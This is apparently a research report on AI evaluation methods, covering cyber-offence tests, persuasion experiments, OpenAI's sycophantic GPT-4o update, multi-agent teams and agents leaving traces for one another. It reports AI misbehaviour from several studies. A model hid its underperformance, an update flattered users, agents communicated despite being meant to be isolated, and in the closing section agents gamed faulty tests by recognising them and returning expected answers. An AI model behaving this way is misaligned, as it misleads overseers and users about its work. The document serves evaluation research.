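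Logs can help an evaluator distinguish these causes. A string of error messages suggests a missing or broken tool, and a run that reaches its limit in the middle of promising work suggests too small a budget. An open refusal also shows in the log, though many tests record it only as a failure. Covert underperformance is harder to spot. The o3 model wrote down its plan, but a model that did not would leave a log much like that of a model that could not do the task. Evaluators can still look for covert underperformance by changing only what they tell the model about the purpose of the work and comparing the results.

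### The evaluator's skill and the unrealistic user

If specialists spend weeks building a scaffold and then let a model run for two days without safeguards, a sceptic can object that the test measured the specialists' skill, or what the model would do under conditions no real user would have.

The first half of the objection depends on what the specialists contributed. Working tools or a longer time limit give a model the means to solve a problem, whereas a hint about where to look gives it part of the solution. Evaluators can check whether a scaffold contains such hints by testing it on tasks its builders had not seen. They can also run it with a weaker model, since a scaffold that supplied most of the solution would raise that model's score nearly as much. When AISI compared older and newer models using the same type of scaffold, the newer ones gained more from large budgets, which suggests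 that the ability to use the budget lay at least partly in the model. In the Zero Energy test, the evaluators gave no hints.

A test result can matter even when the evaluators' skill contributed a lot to it, because other people may have that skill too. Similarly, the Israeli tank crews of 1973 faced Egypt's infantry combined with the skill of its planners.

How realistic the test conditions are depends on which users the evaluator is asking about. AISI says its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as the public uses them. A test of the public version, with ordinary instructions and a modest budget, would better show what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. But Thesis9 notes that OpenAI also offers approved security specialists a version that refuses less often, so some real users work under conditions closer to the test's. Someone who stole a model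 could also remove its safeguards.

Most of the other conditions are within reach. Many people could afford $168. A scaffold is software, so one skilled person can build it and thousands of unskilled people can use it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches the conclusion in its title. It also describes a case in which one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. A standard test would miss this because it starts every model from the beginning, and testing each model alone would also miss what several agents can do together.

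A maximum score is a poor estimate of typical use. A government that took the Zero Energy results as a forecast of what every subscriber could do to every company would overestimate the threat, like the officials who expected ten-ton warheads on London. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing results for both an ordinary and a strong set-up, along with the limits on tokens, turns, money and time, which AISI recommends reporting. Readers can then choose the figure that fits the user in question.

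A success with strong elicitation shows that the capability exists under those conditions, but a failure with weak elicitation shows very little. Even the figure from strong elicitation may understate what the models can do, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might have raised it. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The same figure may overstate how well the models would do against a network that people are defending. RAND recommends adding active defenders to such tests, which would show whether a model that can take over an unwatched network can also do it before somebody notices.

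## AI persuasion

Evaluators now give an AI model a day or more when testing whether it can break into computer networks, but usually only about ten minutes when testing whether it can change people's minds.

In the usual test, a person rates how strongly they agree with a statement, reads a message or chats with a model instructed to persuade them, and immediately rates the statement again. A control group talks about something else. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, some participants had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, others read a single message from it, and the control group chatted about American medicine, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so they can attribute a difference in opinion to the persuasion. The test is also cheap enough to repeat with thousands of people.

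Such a test measures only how argument changes stated opinions in one sitting. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months may trust it more than a survey participant trusts a stranger. Flattery may influence people without any argument. A chatbot could also nudge a user in hundreds of conversations, each time too slightly for a test to detect. People sometimes change what they do without changing what they say they think, or the reverse. And influence can spread, because people repeat what they hear and a single slightly biased model talks to millions of them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, lists political bias, excessive agreeableness and flattery as ways chatbots can change opinions without users noticing.

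### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can measurably change people's views of a political candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to a summary by AEI, an American think tank, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven, and xAI's Grok was the least.

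*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, reports the largest set of experiments on what makes AI persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. An evaluator who tested only single messages would have missed about a third of the effect.

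The team found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried their own post-training. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. It added much less to the large commercial models, and training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added nothing measurable.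 But the small model's improvement means that testing a model as its developer released it can understate how persuasive someone else could make it.

The team also compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, both did worse than the basic instruction, despite their good reputation among campaigners. Personalisation, in which a model tailors its case to what it knows about the listener, had been many people's main worry, but it added only 0.43 points on average. Someone who expected AI persuasion to come from clever psychology or personal data would have mostly overlooked what made the models persuasive.

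The successful methods all packed many factual claims into a conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all the conditions tested, and for 75% among models post-trained by commercial developers.

The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, making about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about seven inaccurate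 claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, got a different result with conspiracy theories. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, they had models argue for or against a theory the participant was unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief about as readily as they could lower it, but models told to give only accurate information were far worse at raising it. One likely reason for the difference is that plenty of true facts support each side of an ordinary policy dispute, while few support a false conspiracy theory.

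Costello and colleagues also did a preliminary test of how influence spreads by asking participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while those that argued for one had little effect, even though they had changed what participants believed. A test that measured only belief would have suggested that the false ideas would spread more than the mock posts indicated.

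### Debaters, canvassers and donations

None of this shows how AI compares with people who persuade for a living. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford released a direct comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI model.

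The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

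| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

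The models' advantage came largely from speed. A model wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The text format therefore also favored the models, since canvassers normally meet people face to face, where they can use their voice, their expression and the awkwardness of refusing. The researchers warn that people may be more or less persuasive in speech than in text, and that friends or doctors may influence people who know them in ways a stranger can't.

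Participants' beliefs about their partner can also matter. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) had people discuss harmless questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that some of them thought was a person. He explains that those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so were persuaded more. If that holds for politics, a test that hides the partner's identity may understate how much a chatbot persuades people who know they are using one.

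Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who draw on that work, note that a conversation can affect attitudes and behaviour differently, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act politically. Evaluators who rank models by how much they change opinions could therefore misjudge which one would get people to sign a petition.

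So in the team's last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller step than setting up a monthly payment, but it still costs the participant money.

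Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about the charity were given a new £1 and did not donate a detectably larger share of it. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Much of the loss may therefore come after the usual follow-up, where a study has one.

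### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

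OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

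Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests also found nothing alarming, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to cause.

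Only the people who chatted with the model informally noticed anything wrong. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. Managers trusted two sets of good figures over these impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had become part of the pre-release checks. Similarly, American studies that named calutrons in the 1970s did not change what analysts looked for in Iraq.

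The user trial was misleading about flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose that one update in ten is too flattering, and that 90% of those updates do well in user trials, compared with 50% of the others. Of 1,000 updates, 90 flattering ones and 450 others would do well, so an update that passed would have a 17% chance of being too flattering, up from 10% before the trial. A clean result in a search for a hidden weapon hardly ever raises the probability that there is one, but a clean result can easily raise the probability of a fault when the trial measures whether people are pleased and the fault is that the product pleases them too much.

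The trial also measured too short a period. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy a flattering answer today and, a month later, regret the decision it encouraged.

The episode is good evidence that a capable company can miss flattery in its own model, but not that flattery is a powerful means of persuasion. OpenAI published no measurement of whether anyone's beliefs or decisions changed. Its own monitoring caught the problem within about three days, although a milder change might have taken much longer. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model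 first.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one of the other missing channels and found it weak. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

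Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a strong effect of this kind. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The effect of covert argument would then probably lie between −0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations, and even the top of that range is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the range, and dropouts would widen it.

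The low figure may be partly because people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. A covert persuader can't easily fix that, because a chatbot that kept changing the subject to taxes would give itself away. So this is a real obstacle to persuasion and not only a weakness of the experiment. But the result could differ for subjects that people raise every day, such as their health or relationships.

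Few people outside a paid study will sit through an open conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants. If covert argument moves every user by 1 point and an open conversation moves a willing listener by 21, the two have the same average effect when one user in 21, about 5%, agrees to listen. Below that share, covert argument would have the larger total effect, provided that its measured effect is not due to chance. A one-point shift could also decide a close election.

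Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Karthik Tadepalli agrees. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI models, yet he finds no evidence that they are changing minds on a large scale. His argument is strong only against claims of large effects. If AI had moved millions of voters by 20 points, pollsters would surely have noticed, but a one-point shift would be lost among the usual polling errors.

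An evaluator who had treated the lack of tests as a sign of danger would therefore have overestimated the power of covert arguments, as American analysts overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002. But the experiment tested only covert arguments about one policy, not flattery, emotional attachment or advice on personal decisions. A weak result for one channel is little evidence of how channels that work differently would perform.

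### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on whether to include persuasion in their published lists of dangerous capabilities to test for. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously, and described a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three areas and leaves persuasion out.

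OpenAI's reason for the change was that the framework covers only severe harms that meet a specific definition, and that the risks of persuasion do not fit it. In a passage quoted in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company adds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentions its work on standards and state laws for labelling the origin of digital content, and its investigations of people who misuse its products for influence operations. Mowshowitz was not convinced. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), read the change more neutrally, as a move to leave persuasion to society and regulators or to address it elsewhere in the company's rules.

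In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. The experiment with the small Llama model lends his criticism some support in the case of persuasion, since extra methods raised the model's persuasive effect by about half.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. A test of how well a model can change people's minds would probably not have caught a model that agreed with everybody. But the case is relevant to OpenAI's plan to manage persuasion outside the framework, because its general rules already discouraged flattery and no release test checked whether the model followed them.

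Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a "critical capability level", a threshold that triggers extra precautions, for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company said the addition built on its own research into how AI models manipulate people. A spokesperson told Axios that it had also developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

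*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers more than the usual persuasion experiment. The researchers studied public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and gave participants decisions with real stakes. They measured a model's *efficacy*, how far it changed beliefs and behaviour, separately from its *propensity*, how far it used manipulative tactics. Participants stated their attitude, either talked with a model or had a comparison without AI, then stated their attitude again and made a choice (Google DeepMind, 2026). The choice adds a measure of behaviour, but the study still measures people before and after an encounter that the researchers arranged.

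The two companies are partly talking about different things. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. OpenAI removed the broad category of persuasion, while Google added the narrower category of manipulation and limited it to severe harm. Both companies use severe harm as their threshold, so they disagree about whether influence over people could reach it.

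Neither company had much evidence on that point when it decided. Later experiments partly support both positions. OpenAI's choice looks more reasonable now than it did at the time, because the covert chatbot had a weak effect and shifts in opinion faded over several months. The donation results and the ease of making a small model more persuasive are reasons to keep testing.

Google's commitment is also more tentative than the headline suggests. In March 2026 the company described its manipulation threshold as exploratory. The next month, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced lower warning levels for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. Google said it might add more as its analysis of threats developed. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm. That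 definition does not cover what happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o flattered ordinary customers without anyone misusing it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what its users liked.

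## AI agents working together

Most tests for dangerous capabilities examine one agent at a time. But companies increasingly run groups of agents that read and build on each other's work. A group may be able to do something that no member could do alone, much as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles and guns covered each other's gaps in 1973.

### Four steps and fifty agents

Suppose a task has four steps and an agent has a 20% chance of completing each one. An agent that tries each step once finishes the task with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. An evaluator who ran the test 100 times would have an 85% chance of seeing no successes.

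An agent with a 20% chance of completing each step of a four-step task has a 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, chance of finishing it. If fifty such agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁵⁰, or about 8%. If all fifty instead try each step together, and any agent that succeeds shares its result before the next step, the group fails a step only when all fifty agents fail it. That has probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so the group's chance of completing all four steps is over 99.9%.

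Part of this difference comes from extra effort. The sharing agents make 200 attempts at a step, while the separate agents make only about 62, because most of them drop out early. If the separate agents could restart from the beginning until they had also made 200 attempts, their chance of success would rise to about 23%. The rest comes from keeping partial progress. When a separate agent completes the first step and fails the second, it loses its work on the first.

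A single agent could also save each success and retry each failed step until it worked, which would take 20 attempts on average. So a long enough test of one agent, with a suitable scaffold, might reveal what a group could do. But this assumes that the agent's tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as its first, and agents often get stuck. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100. Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Spending the same hours on two agents that shared notes raised it by 5.4 points.

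### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 99.9% assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, and that agents can recognise a success and pass it on. Weakening these assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| What the fifty agents do | Chance of completing all four steps |
|---|---|
| Work separately | 8% |
| Share every success | Over 99.9% |
| Share, but try only five different approaches between them | 20% |
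| Share, but pick out the correct result 80% of the time | 41% |
| Share, but pick a result at random | 0.16% |

Agents that run on the same model are often far from independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen chose the same name for their code branch. In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents with different models, instructions or histories would presumably vary more.

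*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a team's performance depends on recognising a correct answer. In the study, teams of three models learned from practice problems how to organise their discussions. On tests of knowledge and logic, one team produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of the problems but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%. Across eight tests, teams improved most on their best member where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect. An agent trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether it has succeeded, so hacking fits the four-step example better than a task like political forecasting.

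Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four received favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17 to 36% of the time.

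### Where groups do better

Wang and colleagues' main experiment closely resembles the four-step example. They gave agents 12 long tasks, such as speeding up software for graphics chips, writing a formal mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent ran on a small, freely available model and had 12 hours. An automatic scorer could check every attempt, so agents could tell when they had succeeded. Some agents worked alone, and others in teams of ten that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

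On eight of the 12 tasks, the average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten separate agents. The advantage grew with the number of agents. With 100 agents in ten teams, the best team scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents. On the mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

A simple model of chance explains why more separate agents can't easily catch up. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is

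*μ* + *σa*

where *a* is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and only 2.51 for 100, because each further draw adds less. On the machine-learning task, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1, or 13% more. The measured advantage was 17%. Working together raised the average by more than the team lost by making fewer attempts.

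On the browser task, which matters most for safety, a single agent averaged 3.75 on a 16-point scale and a team averaged 5.40. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

Anthropic also had 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 new flaws, while agents working separately found 21. These totals exaggerate the benefit of working together, because the group used about four times as many tokens and roughly half of its findings lay outside the parts of the code where the separate agents had to look. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group's much larger search still missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

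A group might do well only because different members can solve different problems. To test for this, Pappu and colleagues compared their mathematics and physics team with a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct answer if any member produced one alone. The selector would have scored 59.0%, and the team scored 66.7%. The team's strongest member scored 48.8% alone, and 58.7% when given about as much computing power as the whole team used. On one competition problem, all three models first gave wrong answers, so an evaluator who tested them separately would have recorded three failures. One had the central idea but had miscounted. When they worked together, another corrected the count and the third checked the result.

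### Where coordination costs more than it brings

In the four-step example, one success in fifty is enough, but many tasks require every part to succeed. If ten agents each write one part of a program and each part has a 90% chance of fitting with the rest, the whole program works only 35% of the time.

Programming tests show losses of this kind. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two agents each add a different feature to the same software, and compared them with one agent that added both. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent did. Messages between the agents reduced direct clashes between their changes but did not raise their success rate. Many messages were vague or late, and agents did not always do what they had said they would. More detailed instructions may not help much. *The Specification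 Gap* (2026) found that splitting a programming job between two agents lowered scores by 25 to 30 percentage points even with the most complete instructions.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, test and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same total number of working steps. On financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at once, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. One such task takes a single agent three moves, each depending on the one before. A team with a coordinator divided it into researching the recipe,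 checking the inventory and making the object, although only making the object was necessary.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because their formula explained only 37% of the variation in results.

Larger teams and more management can make agents perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four. They ran only one to five teams of each large size, so the exact figures are uncertain. The largest teams probably did worse because agents copy whichever solution is ahead, which helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single idea. In three other comparisons, teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than teams without a manager,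 and worse than agents working separately. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not read each other's findings.

Some reported gains from teamwork come from extra computing power. A common mistake is to compare a team that produces many answers with a model that produces one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked nine published studies for this problem. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no advantage when the single model could also make several attempts. In one of these studies, a single answer was right 67% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent matched or beat several on questions that require a chain of reasoning, when both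 were allowed the same amount of thinking.

Whether a group of agents succeeds through discussion or through sheer computing power matters little when assessing danger, because an attacker can use both. It matters more when designing the test. If separate attempts do as well as a team, an evaluator can estimate what a group can do by running one agent many times. If the agents succeed by repairing each other's work, as those in Pappu and colleagues' team did, the evaluator has to test the group itself. The test also has to be repeated, because *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that measurements on one task varied widely from session to session even with the same model.

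The losses may also be shrinking. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but combined few of them into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, mainly by keeping to separate files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that combined most of its changes while working extensively on shared files. All the games were bad, but CooperBench's results for GPT-5 are too old to treat as a limit on today's agents.

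### General capability from limited systems

Groups of agents might become capable in a much broader sense. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first arise from a network of agents, none of them general. They call this a "patchwork AGI", and define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that one company will build AGI as a single system, which the company can then test.

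The argument starts from the uneven abilities of present systems. An agent may reason very well about one problem and fail at an easier one, and agents with different tools and scaffolds are good at different things. Using the most powerful model for every job is also expensive, so businesses have reason to use cheaper specialists when they are good enough. Common communication standards increasingly let agents find each other and exchange work. If a network can send each part of a task to an agent that can do it, the network as a whole may eventually be able to do everything people can.

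One example is a group of AI agents writing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. A fourth assigns the work and combines the results. Each agent lacks something the report requires, but together they can produce the report.

Kim and colleagues' results support the choice of example, since teams gained most in financial analysis. But their single agent, which had the same tools as the team, still succeeded about a third of the time. The specialists in the example lack mainly tools, and a developer could give all of these to one agent. The economic part of the argument has some experimental support, since Wang and colleagues found that teams running on their small model beat OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price on four of eight tasks.

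The claim that such gains would add up to general intelligence is harder to support. A network that is good at dividing up financial research may be bad at planning, where every team in Kim and colleagues' study did worse than a single agent. Single models are also improving fast. *Distributional AGI Safety* said that most models could only complete software tasks shorter than three hours, and the best agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This reduces the need to assemble general ability from specialists, although better models could also improve networks.

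Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern large future networks. Their point about testing holds even if patchwork AGI never appears. A company can test its own model before release, but nobody is in a position to test a network whose members belong to many companies. It might also be unclear when such a network has arrived. Its abilities could grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better way of assigning work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

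### Pages left behind by searches

Agents can pass information to each other even when nobody has given them a way to send messages. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case from its tests of agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search into a permanent public page, with the words of the search in its address. The agents' searches created such pages, and later agents working on the same questions came across them. One agent correctly worked out that other AI agents had created the pages while searching for answers to the same question.

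Biologists use the term stigmergy for communication through traces left in a shared environment, as when ants follow a scent that another ant laid as it walked. The evaluators had given the agents web search, and on some sites each search left a page that later agents could read, even though searching looks like a way only to read. Even a page without an answer could be informative, because the search could reveal how an earlier agent had broken down the question or what it had guessed.

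Evaluators can't assume agents are isolated just because they run at different times and share no message system. Their attempts also may not be independent, because agents with the same question tend to search for similar things and are likely to find each other's pages. Each new round of testing can leave more of these pages.

The observation is much weaker evidence of intent. The agents were searching for answers, and the sites created the pages without the agents requesting them. Nothing suggests that an agent chose its words to help a later one. Working out where a page came from also doesn't show that an agent planned to leave one. Better evidence of intent would be a search whose wording served only to inform a later reader, especially if agents stopped writing such searches when they had no successors.

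It is also unclear whether the pages helped anyone. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, but the changes were tiny. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents communicated with each other even though they were meant to be isolated, and together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

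### How cheating spreads

Agents that share their successes can also spread ways of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

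Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

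Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models differed widely. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

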